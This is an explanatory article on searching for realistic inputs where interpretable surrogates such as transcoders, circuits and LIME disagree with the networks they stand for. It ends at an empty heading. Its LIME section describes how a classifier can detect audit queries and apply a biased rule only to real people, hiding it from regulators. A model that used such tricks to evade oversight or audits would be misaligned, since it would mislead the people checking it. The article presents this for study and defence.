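# Searching for realistic inputs on which an interpretable surrogate and its neural network disagree

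## Surrogates, disagreement and realistic inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training tunes those numbers until the function gives good outputs on example data, but nobody writes down the rules that result. People therefore often build an interpretable surrogate, a simpler, readable model that stands in for all or part of the network. For example, a bank's auditor might approximate a credit-scoring network with a short decision tree, or a safety researcher might swap parts of a language model for components whose activity has readable labels. They then study the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network.

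Conclusions about a neural network drawn from its surrogate are only as reliable as the match between the two. Researchers usually check this match by running both on a sample of ordinary inputs and reporting an average, which reveals little about rare failures. A more demanding check uses optimisation to search for the inputs on which the surrogate and network disagree most. But the search tends to end at images of static or strings of random characters that nobody would ever give the system. Restricting it to realistic inputs, meaning inputs that could plausibly occur in the use that a claim covers, takes some care, and researchers differ on how much disagreements on other inputs matter.

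Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $x$ for an input.

### Kinds of surrogate

The simplest surrogate is a small distilled model: a decision tree, a rule list or a linear formula that somebody fits to the network's own answers. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) scores such a model by its fidelity, the share of a set of inputs $X$ on which it gives the network's answer:

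$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[g(x) = f(x)]$$

The paper is about how this score can mislead. An algorithm called LaundryML searches for small models with high fidelity to an unfair network but low measured unfairness, so that the network's explanation looks fair.

Other surrogates work inside the network. Researchers built most of them for transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for reading such networks and gives the working definitions.

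A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $h$ at one point in the network, encodes them as a much longer list $z$ of features, only a few of them active, and rebuilds $h$ from those few. Training minimises

$$\|h - \text{Dec}(z)\|_2^2 + \alpha\|z\|_1, \qquad z = \text{Enc}(h),$$

where the squared term penalises poor reconstruction and the $\alpha$ term penalises feature activity. The hope is that each feature responds to one thing a person can name. A transcoder has the same build and a different target: from an MLP's input it predicts the MLP's output, so it stands in for a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

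Replacing every MLP in a network with transcoders produces a replacement model, which is a surrogate for the whole network. For an 18-layer language model that Barez and colleagues discuss, the full replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about 50 per cent of prompts from a large text collection, and there are few tests on unusual or adversarial text. To study a single prompt, analysts often freeze the original's attention patterns and add correction terms at each layer to make up the difference between the two models. This local version reproduces the network exactly on that prompt. If the corrections are recomputed for every input, the local version cannot be used to search for disagreements, because it matches the network on every input by construction.

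A circuit is a subset of the network's own components that somebody claims carries out one task, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Testing it requires activation patching: overwriting part of the network's internal state with values from elsewhere to see what changes. If $S$ is the overwritten part, $\tilde h_S$ the new values and $M$ a score computed from the output, the effect on input $x$ is

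$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

The replacement values may come from a run on a different input or an average over many inputs, or they may be zeros. To treat a circuit as a surrogate, researchers patch everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. The surrogate $g$ is therefore the network itself with most of its state overwritten, and different replacement values give a different $g$.

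### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement is a measured difference between the outputs of surrogate and network on one input; call it $D(f(x), g(x))$. The crudest version records whether the top answer changed. A finer one is the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Searching for different top answers and searching for high KL divergence can favor different inputs. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question and the surrogate gives it 0.6, their top answers match, but the KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$ nats. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the top answers differ, but the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats. KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. With the surrogate's distribution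 first, the divergence in the 0.9 and 0.6 case is about 0.31 nats.

For surrogates of internal parts, one must also choose between measuring error in the activations and error in the network's final output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders. It compares transcoders with a simpler surrogate that keeps only the most active neurons of each MLP and adds a learned linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, the simpler surrogate reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original. Some of what a transcoder captures evidently makes no difference to behaviour. A search for the largest reconstruction error may therefore end at an input on which the final outputs hardly differ.

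Neither measure is enough to tell whether the surrogate works the same way as the network, because two models can compute the same answer by different steps. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

### The search problem

With $R$ for the set of realistic inputs, the search is

$$\max_{x \in R} \; D(f(x), g(x)).$$

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, ran essentially this search with no $R$ at all. They compared pairs of image classifiers, so their results concern two networks and not a surrogate and its source. For a pair A and B and two digits, say 7 and 3, the core of their score is

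$$\min\{p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\},$$

which is high only if A confidently sees a 7 where B confidently sees a 3. Starting from white noise, they changed the image step by step in whatever direction raised the score. With two ordinary classifiers the outcome was usually an image that meant nothing to people. One of those classifiers had even had non-digit images in its training, and it still found digits in the mess. When one of the pair was instead a generative model, which classifies by how well an image fits a learned picture of each digit, the search almost always produced a recognisable digit. So an unrestricted search does not have to end in nonsense; it depends on where the two models differ most.

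Golan and colleagues wanted strange images, as a severe test of which classifier resembles human vision. Whichever way people judged an image, at least one model had to be wrong. A surrogate has a different standard to meet, because the network's output is the right answer by definition, however odd. What remains open is which inputs ought to count, and there are five common ways to fix that:

- A density model, trained to estimate how probable an input is, supplies either a threshold below which inputs are out of bounds or a penalty that grows as they become less probable. In text searches the penalty is usually a fluency penalty, a cost for wording that a language model finds improbable.
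- A generator, trained to produce images or text like the data, limits the search to its own outputs. The DiG-IN method, for example, looks among a diffusion model's images for ones on which two classifiers disagree. A generator or density model in this role is a generative prior.
- A perturbation budget limits how far the search may move from a real input, by some chosen distance.
- A list of permitted transformations, such as dimming a photograph or swapping a word for a synonym, allows only changes that supposedly leave the meaning alone.
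- A finite pool of real inputs reduces the search to picking the worst case in the pool. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, the pool for the end-to-end comparison is a fixed set of 512 prompts.

All five are stand-ins for validity, meaning whether a test input is still the kind the system is meant to handle, and any of them can misjudge it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) define a neighbourhood of a sentence by taking, for each word, every point between its synonyms in the model's numerical representation of words. This set is mathematically convenient, but most of its points don't correspond to any sentence.

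For any choice of $R$, the largest disagreement a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A search that finds no disagreement doesn't rule one out among the inputs it didn't try. Ladner and Althoff pair their search with formal verification, which computes an upper bound on the disagreement over the whole set, so the true maximum lies between the two bounds.

### Why an unrestricted search leaves the data

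Natural data fill very little of the space of possible inputs. The thin region they occupy is called the data manifold, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. For example, each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, but 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance across the set (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*).

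Fitting $g$ to $f$ on such data compares the two only where the data lie. $g$ can change freely in directions where the data do not vary, and the fitting error stays the same. The same is true of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are trained on activations that also occupy only part of their space. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Any smooth function on the manifold can be extended to the whole space with the same values on the manifold and any chosen slopes perpendicular to it.

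Their example is a bank that scores applicants by gender, with weight 0.9, and income, with weight 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add the term $1000 \times (0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score without changing any decision, because the term is zero for every real applicant. But a search that can set taxes separately from income can reach inputs where this term is not zero. If taxes are 0.01 too low, in the model's units, the score rises by 10, enough to raise the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.99995.

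The network has loose ends of its own. Melamed and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. The components of the first-layer weights that point out of the subspace never receive a training signal, so they keep their random starting values. With $d$ input dimensions, $\ell$ of them perpendicular to the data, and $k$ of $m$ hidden units active at a data point, the slope of the network out of the subspace is, with high probability, at least

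$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}.$$

If half the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are flat, that comes to 0.47. The setting is idealised, and the paper shows that smaller starting weights or a penalty on weight size reduces the effect. Still, the effect explains why off-manifold behaviour is so hard for a surrogate to copy. Some of that behaviour is randomness left over from the starting weights, and the data contain no information about it.

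A search also has a great deal of room to move among unrealistic inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from noise images and adjusted them until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90 per cent confident of a chosen class. By a variance-based measure of dimension, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, against roughly 10 for natural images of one class. Part of that spread must come from the starting noise, but the classifier became confident without that noise being removed. Following the slope of $D$ from an arbitrary start does not by itself steer a search towards photographs.

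A restricted search can still succeed. Adversarial examples are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. They ordinarily leave the manifold, but *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) shows that some lie on it and that an approximate model of the manifold is enough to find these.

### A worked example

Let the network be $f = x_1 + 5x_2$ and the surrogate $g = x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 respectively. The surrogate then accounts for 99.75 per cent of the variance in $f$. A sensible fitting procedure would also produce this surrogate, since minimising squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient removes $x_2$ once the penalty weight exceeds 0.001.

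According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), overfitted linear classifiers behave much like a model with a coefficient of 5 on an input that hardly varies, so that example is less contrived than it may look. As regularisation weakens, these classifiers rely more on low-variance components, where small differences help to fit the training set.

The gap is $|f - g| = 5|x_2|$, which averages about 0.04 on the data. A search over all $x_2$ between −1 and 1 finds a maximum gap of 5 at the edge of the range. This is more than a hundred times the average, but it occurs 100 standard deviations from the mean.

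Now add a penalty. The search maximises the gap plus $\lambda$ times the log of the Gaussian density, which for $x_2 > 0$ and up to a constant is

$$5x_2 - \lambda\,\frac{x_2^2}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 5x_2 - 5000\,\lambda\, x_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x_2 = 0.0005/\lambda$ and a gap of $0.0025/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the search finds a gap of 0.0025, and the surrogate appears very accurate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it finds a gap of 0.25 at an input five standard deviations from the mean. An input that extreme occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. The functions and data are the same in both runs, so the difference in results comes from the penalty weight.

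The heavy penalty does worse than no search at all. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.06 gives a gap smaller than the 0.04 that one would expect from a real input picked at random, because the penalty pulls towards the most probable input and there the gap happens to be zero. Nor does a weight that suits one surrogate carry over to the next: double the coefficient of $x_2$ and the same $\lambda$ ends twice as far out. Other ways of drawing $R$ give other answers:

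| Restriction on the search | Where it ends ($x_2$) | Gap found |
|---|---|---|
| Only $\lvert x_2\rvert \le 1$ | 1 | 5 |
| Density penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Density penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Density threshold at three standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Budget of 0.01 around a real input with $x_2 = 0.01$ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Pool of 1,000 real inputs | about 0.034 | about 0.17 |
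| Permitted transformations that alter only $x_1$ | unchanged | no more than at the start |
| Generator that reproduces only $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |

The last row is worrying because the generative prior has the same gap as the surrogate, so the search finds no disagreement. This happens when the prior is built by compressing these data to their single most variable direction, a standard way to build a rough model of a manifold, which keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$.

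A hard limit can be difficult to optimise under, although it would avoid the heavy dependence on $\lambda$. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features of the data. Strict projection onto a learned manifold failed in their early experiments, whereas a soft penalty was easy to train with and tolerated an imperfect model of the manifold. They were adjusting models rather than inputs, but a search over inputs faces a similar trade-off.

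### Four readings of a disagreement

Suppose a search returns an input on which $f$ and $g$ clearly differ. There are four things this can mean.

The surrogate may err on a realistic input, as it does at $x_2 = 0.03$ in the example. About one real input in 370 lies at least that far out, and on those the surrogate is off by 0.15 or more. A claim that $g$ tracks $f$ to within 0.1 on all ordinary inputs would therefore be false.

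The network may have a quirk that the surrogate misses. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. A surrogate based on the animals' shapes would agree with the classifier on nearly every photograph but disagree on a phone photograph of a tiger. The surrogate has failed to describe the network, but the more important discovery is the network's quirk, which may be the most useful thing a search can find for a safety audit. Recognising a quirk requires examining $f$ by itself. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the language model's own next-token prediction changed in 21 per cent of cases, so a surrogate whose features also changed was not necessarily at fault.

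The surrogate may be outside its stated domain, the set or distribution of inputs on which someone claims it is faithful. A gap of 5 at $x_2 = 1$ is an example of this if the claim covered only data like the training data, but not if the claim was that the network is safe on any input a user types. People dispute whether a safety claim may be restricted to a limited domain, but the domain has to be recorded before the search begins, because otherwise every counterexample can be ruled out afterwards.

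The test procedure may also have caused the disagreement. Activation patching can put the network into a combination of internal states that no input produces. Attention patterns frozen from one prompt may not suit another, and an optimiser can push a generator into malformed images that its makers never saw. In such cases, the test is no longer comparing the network and surrogate that people use. Rerunning the input through both, with nothing frozen or overwritten, exposes a patching or freezing artefact, but a person has to look at the images to catch malformed ones.

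## LIME: a surrogate fitted to inputs that never occur

Some methods build the surrogate from unrealistic inputs, which can mislead people before any search for disagreements begins. One widely used example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains one decision at a time by fitting a small linear formula to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It needs only those outputs, so it works on any classifier.

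### How LIME builds its surrogate

To explain the network's output on an input $x$, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of $x$. For text it deletes random words, for a photograph it greys out random patches, and for a table it draws new values.
2. It runs the network on each copy $z$ and records $f(z)$.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
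4. It fits a linear surrogate $g$ with few non-zero coefficients by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original the copy keeps. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

LIME can be useful for finding out when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was 94 per cent accurate at telling newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The explanation gave weight to words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared almost only in the atheism posts.

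Tabular LIME is only loosely local, though. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses its default settings. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data. To make a perturbed copy of the input, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value from it. The copy's weight in the fit depends only on how many features have left their original bin. With the default bandwidth the paper gives, a copy that has left all of them still has a weight of $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$, against 1 for a copy that has left none. LIME therefore fits the surrogate to points from across each feature's range.

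### Applicants who cannot exist

LIME also draws each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that its samples therefore do not preserve correlations between features, even tight ones.

Suppose a lender's applicants are aged 20 to 59, with a quarter in each ten-year band. Nobody started work before 20, and nearly everyone has worked without a break since. Age and years worked then combine as follows:

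| Age | 0–9 years worked | 10–19 | 20–29 | 30–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | common | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 30–39 | unusual | common | impossible | impossible |
| 40–49 | unusual | unusual | common | impossible |
| 50–59 | unusual | unusual | unusual | common |

LIME samples all 16 cells equally often, so only four in 16 of its samples look like ordinary applicants. Six describe people who cannot exist, such as a 25-year-old with 35 years of work experience. The other six describe unusual but possible people, such as a 55-year-old who has worked for five years.

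Suppose the network rejects everyone under 40 in the common cells, but in the other 12 cells it rejects anyone whose application number is odd. We use LIME to explain why the network rejected a 25-year-old with three years of work and an odd application number. If all samples count equally, the surrogate's coefficients are 0.75 for the odd number and 0.17 each for age and years worked. If the network instead rejected the under-40s in every cell, the coefficients would be 0.67 for age and zero for the other two.

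If a score above 0.5 counts as a rejection, this surrogate agrees with the network on 87.5 per cent of LIME's samples but only 50 per cent of common applicants. It also wrongly implies that the same 25-year-old would have got the loan with an even application number.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the user the result. In this example, that estimate would be reassuring because it uses the same unrealistic samples used to fit the surrogate.

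### Hiding a biased rule

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into an attack. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and must let a regulator query it. The company combines three parts: a biased rule $b$, an innocent rule $\psi$, and a detector $d$ that outputs 1 for records that look real and 0 for records that look perturbed. The deployed classifier is

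$$f(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } d(x) = 1,\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } d(x) = 0.\end{cases}$$

To build the detector, Slack and colleagues perturbed real records the way LIME does, then trained an off-the-shelf random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to tell the originals from the perturbed copies. They used a LIME setting that adds random noise to each feature instead of drawing values from bins, but both settings treat the features separately.

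They tried this on three datasets, with a tenth of each held out for testing:

- COMPAS has records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores for reoffending. The biased rule used only race.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities. The biased rule used only racial make-up.
- German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only gender.

For the first two datasets, the innocent rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. For German Credit, it used the loan rate as a share of income.

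The classifier gave the biased rule's answer on every held-out record in all three datasets. Yet LIME ranked the innocent feature first for all held-out records in COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and for 91 per cent in German Credit. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient on race from −0.42 to 0.0 and its coefficient on the made-up feature from 0.0 to 0.42. Large changes to how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance made no difference.

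The attack worked less well on SHAP, a related method that scores each feature by its average effect on the output when added to different sets of other features. With one innocent feature, the attack pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. But the version built against SHAP gave the biased rule's answer on only 75 to 91 per cent of real records, because its detector misclassified some of them as perturbed. The attack failed when the detector could not distinguish real records from perturbed ones, and both methods then ranked race first.

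None of the classifiers in this experiment was a neural network, but LIME uses only a classifier's outputs, so the same construction works for neural networks. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, got a similar result with a neural network and without any detector. They trained a network to predict income from census records, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data. The usual Shapley calculation, which splices records together without regard to correlations, now gave sex no importance.

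The surrogate in Slack and colleagues' experiment can match the classifier well on perturbed inputs while describing the wrong rule for real people. A search for disagreements would find few among LIME's own samples but would soon find one among real defendants, since it needs only a defendant whose race and made-up feature imply different predictions. Realistic inputs therefore matter both for fitting a surrogate and for finding where it disagrees with the classifier.

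### Two distributions to keep apart

Nobody has to be cheating for the samples to mislead. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, separates two things that LIME's users often run together. The fitting distribution is where the explainer draws inputs to build the surrogate. The evaluation distribution, $\mu$, covers the inputs on which somebody wants the surrogate to be right. Burger measures disagreement over the second:

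$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big].$$

The first of three experiments used a small neural network that sorted points in a plane into two classes. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a surrogate around each, using 3,000 randomly shifted copies of the point. On fresh copies from the same distribution, the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's predicted probabilities was 0.054. For copies within 0.3 units of the original point, it was 0.109, a typical gap of about 33 percentage points. Only 4.3 per cent of the copies fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average, even though the explanation was supposed to describe that region.

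The second experiment tested perturbation validity, meaning whether the altered records could be real. Burger distinguishes records that are merely improbable from records that break a hard rule, such as a negative age. In the breast tumour data, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise to them put 66 per cent of samples in regions where real data are sparse, compared with 12 per cent for noise that preserved the correlation.

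Preserving correlations did not reduce violations of physical constraints. On five numerical features from US census records, 72.9 per cent of samples with independent noise broke a constraint, compared with 73.2 per cent of samples with correlated noise. Most people in those records have no capital gains and no capital losses. Adding symmetric noise around zero makes each of these values negative half the time, so with independent noise at least one is negative in three quarters of the samples generated for them. Resampling nearby real records broke no constraints.

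The third experiment tested whether this affects the surrogate. Burger fitted surrogates to explain 250 decisions of a random forest trained on six census features, then compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 nearest held-out real records. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0172 for surrogates fitted to LIME's samples and 0.0064 for those fitted to real records from the neighbourhood. The top feature differed between the two methods in 90 per cent of cases, whereas redrawing the real records changed it in 8 per cent.

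The evidence doesn't show that broken correlations cause the disagreement. When Burger took the nearby real records and shuffled every feature independently, disagreement hardly rose, to 0.0066. But that test was mild. An anomaly detector flagged only 4.8 per cent of the shuffled records, compared with 36 per cent of LIME's, presumably because neighbours resemble one another and swapping their values rarely produces an unusual record. LIME's sampler also spreads its samples more widely, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that spread from the effect of broken correlations.

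### Sampling closer to the data

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tried to draw more realistic samples for photographs. Instead of greying out patches, they blurred them, added noise or changed the contrast, since real photographs often have such flaws. They also tried measuring the distance between the original and the altered copy with a formula that imitates human vision.

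For an image-classifying transformer, they compared the explanation of each picture with that of a distorted version. The vision-based distance always made the two explanations more similar. Matching the patch changes to the picture's distortion made them more similar with LIME's usual distance, but not consistently with the vision-based one. The test measured only how stable the explanations were, and a stable explanation can still be wrong about the network. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could approximate the true distribution, surrogates moved closer to the one fitted to real data as the samples became more realistic.

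For tables there is a sterner test, which is whether realistic samples defeat Slack and colleagues' attack. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's noise with records from a generative adversarial network, a generator trained against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. They also used that second network to discard unconvincing samples. The table gives the percentage of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first:

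| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic samples | Realistic samples, attacker has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| German Credit | 0 | 60.8 | 28.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The defence nearly solves the problem on COMPAS but mostly fails on Communities and Crime, which has 100 features. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, had similar trouble there with other generators and explain it convincingly. Many of the features are shares of one population that must add up to 1. Generators are unlikely to get these sums right, and a detector can learn to spot the errors. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja add that a regulator needs only a few accurate explanations to become suspicious, so even a low success rate has some value.

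### What realistic sampling costs

The first drawback is that someone must also verify the generator, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods like LIME. They still recommend keeping queries on the data manifold. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that one of their three generators made LIME easier to deceive, probably because its settings were badly chosen.

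Realistic samples also make it harder to tell which features the network uses. In the lending example, if the sampler produces only common applicants, age and years worked always change band together, so a linear fit cannot separate them. LIME's small default penalty on large coefficients would split the credit equally, at 0.33 each, although the network uses only age for these applicants. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in Shapley values. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index. The version of the Shapley calculation that accounts for correlations still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

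Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone studying a disease may want credit spread over every informative feature, but a rejected borrower needs to know which features the model responds to. In their loan experiment, changing the features ranked highest by independent sampling lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by the other method. They therefore prefer independent sampling for most explanations of a model. The argument is sound for their linear model, which applies the same formula to every input, but Slack and colleagues' classifier applies a different rule to inputs that look unrealistic.

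Finally, a sampler that produces only common records gives no information about how the network handles unusual ones. In the lending example, ordinary LIME's large coefficient on the odd application number was wrong for the 25-year-old but correct for a 55-year-old with five years of work. Such people do apply for loans, but a generator trained on the lender's records would seldom produce one, and the resulting surrogate would not show that the network's output for them depends on the application number.

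## DiG-IN: diffusion images on which two classifiers disagree

A generator that supplies realistic samples for fitting a surrogate can also restrict a search for disagreements to realistic inputs. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to search for images that one classifier confidently puts in a class and another does not. The classifiers in each pair were ordinary networks, neither built to explain the other. But the method needs only the two models' outputs and gradients, so in principle it also works on a network and its surrogate.

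### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues ran an earlier version of this search without a generator, starting from white noise. They called the resulting images controversial stimuli and had people judge them.

Their first experiment used nine classifiers of handwritten digits. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of digits, say 7 and 3, they maximised

$$\min\{p_A(7 \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(7 \mid x)\}.$$

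The second and fourth terms are there because these classifiers could report several digits in one image, or none. An image counted as controversial if its score reached 0.75, and some searches never found one.

Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 real ones for how likely each digit was to be present. A generative classifier, which has a separate learned model of how each digit looks, predicted their ratings best. On the 100 real digits alone, however, the ordinary classifiers predicted the ratings better. In a second experiment, with 60 people and seven classifiers of small colour photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. No classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did.

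An unrestricted search looks for the inputs on which the two models differ most, even if those inputs are unrealistic. The reversal on real digits shows that if an auditor ranks surrogates by their worst disagreement with the network in such a search, the top-ranked surrogate may not be the one that best matches the network on real inputs.

### How DiG-IN searches

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The conditioning, a list of numbers that encodes the text prompt, steers the result at each step.

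Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step. DiG-IN uses one called DDIM, which does not. DDIM treats the latent $z_t$, with $t$ steps to go, as a mixture of a clean latent, with weight $s_t$, and noise, with weight $n_t$. The weights are preset: as the image gets cleaner, $s_t$ rises towards 1 and $n_t$ falls towards 0. If $\epsilon$ is the noise that the model predicts in $z_t$, each step computes

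$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - n_t\,\epsilon}{s_t}, \qquad z_{t-1} = s_{t-1}\,\hat z + n_{t-1}\,\epsilon.$$

The first formula gives the model's current guess at the clean latent, $\hat z$. The second mixes that guess with a smaller amount of the same predicted noise. Nothing here is random, so the finished image $x$ is a fixed function of the starting latent $z_T$ and the conditioning $C_t$ at each step. The search can therefore follow slopes:

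1. Draw a random $z_T$ and encode the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the name of a class $y$.
2. Run 25 denoising steps and decode the result into an image $x$.
3. Compute the difference in confidence, $p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers.
4. Trace the slope of this difference back through the classifiers, the decoder and all 25 steps, to $z_T$ and to every $C_t$.
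5. Change $z_T$ and the $C_t$ slightly in the direction that raises the difference, and repeat from step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

DiG-IN also adjusts a second set of conditioning vectors, which start out as the encoding of an empty prompt.

The settings keep the search close to its starting point. The optimiser changes each number by roughly the step size in each round. For $z_T$ the step size is 0.00025, so an entry moves by about 0.004 at most over 15 rounds, whereas a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1. The step size for the conditioning is 100 times larger, so most of the visible change presumably comes from changes to the conditioning.

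Unlike Golan and colleagues' score, this one is asymmetric. It rewards images that $f$ assigns to class $y$ and $g$ does not, regardless of which other class $g$ assigns them to. Auditing a surrogate would require running the search in both directions, because a feature that only the surrogate responds to would show up only when the surrogate takes the role of $f$.

As a further safeguard, DiG-IN averages the score in step 3 over 16 random crops of the image, each with a little added noise. The crops and noise tend to remove disagreements that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, so the search favours changes that people can see.

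### What the search found

One pair consisted of two image transformers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. Both usually classified Stable Diffusion's initial images correctly. When the search raised the robust classifier's confidence and lowered the standard one's to zero, objects kept their shape but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This fits earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape.

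But the generator might also have caused the cartoon look. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) found that the images diffusion models give the highest probability are often cartoon-like or blurry, even when the training data contain no such images. In the reverse search, Augustin and colleagues started from the same pictures but favoured the standard classifier, and got richer textures and large changes of shape. Both runs used the same generator, so the difference between the results must come from the classifiers.

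A second comparison found errors that would be hard to guess. CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. Augustin and colleagues set it against ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The search favoured CLIP's confidence and turned up four errors:

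| What the image shows | Class that CLIP chose |
|---|---|
| Waffles | Waffle iron |
| A stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge |
| A spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon |
| The words "space bar" against a starry background | Space bar |

In each case, CLIP apparently responded to parts of the class name instead of the object it denotes. Replacing ConvNeXt with a different classifier led the search to the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP. Swapping surrogates in the same way would help distinguish a network's quirk from a surrogate's error. If two very different surrogates of one network lead the search to the same kind of picture, the network is probably doing something unusual on such pictures.

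Differences between two classifiers trained on ImageNet were subtler, and people would be unlikely to think of writing prompts to test for them. ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while a transformer labelled them "red wine". Only the transformer labelled a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes as a tabby, and only ConvNeXt gave that label to a wider shot without visible eyes.

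### Confirmation with real photographs

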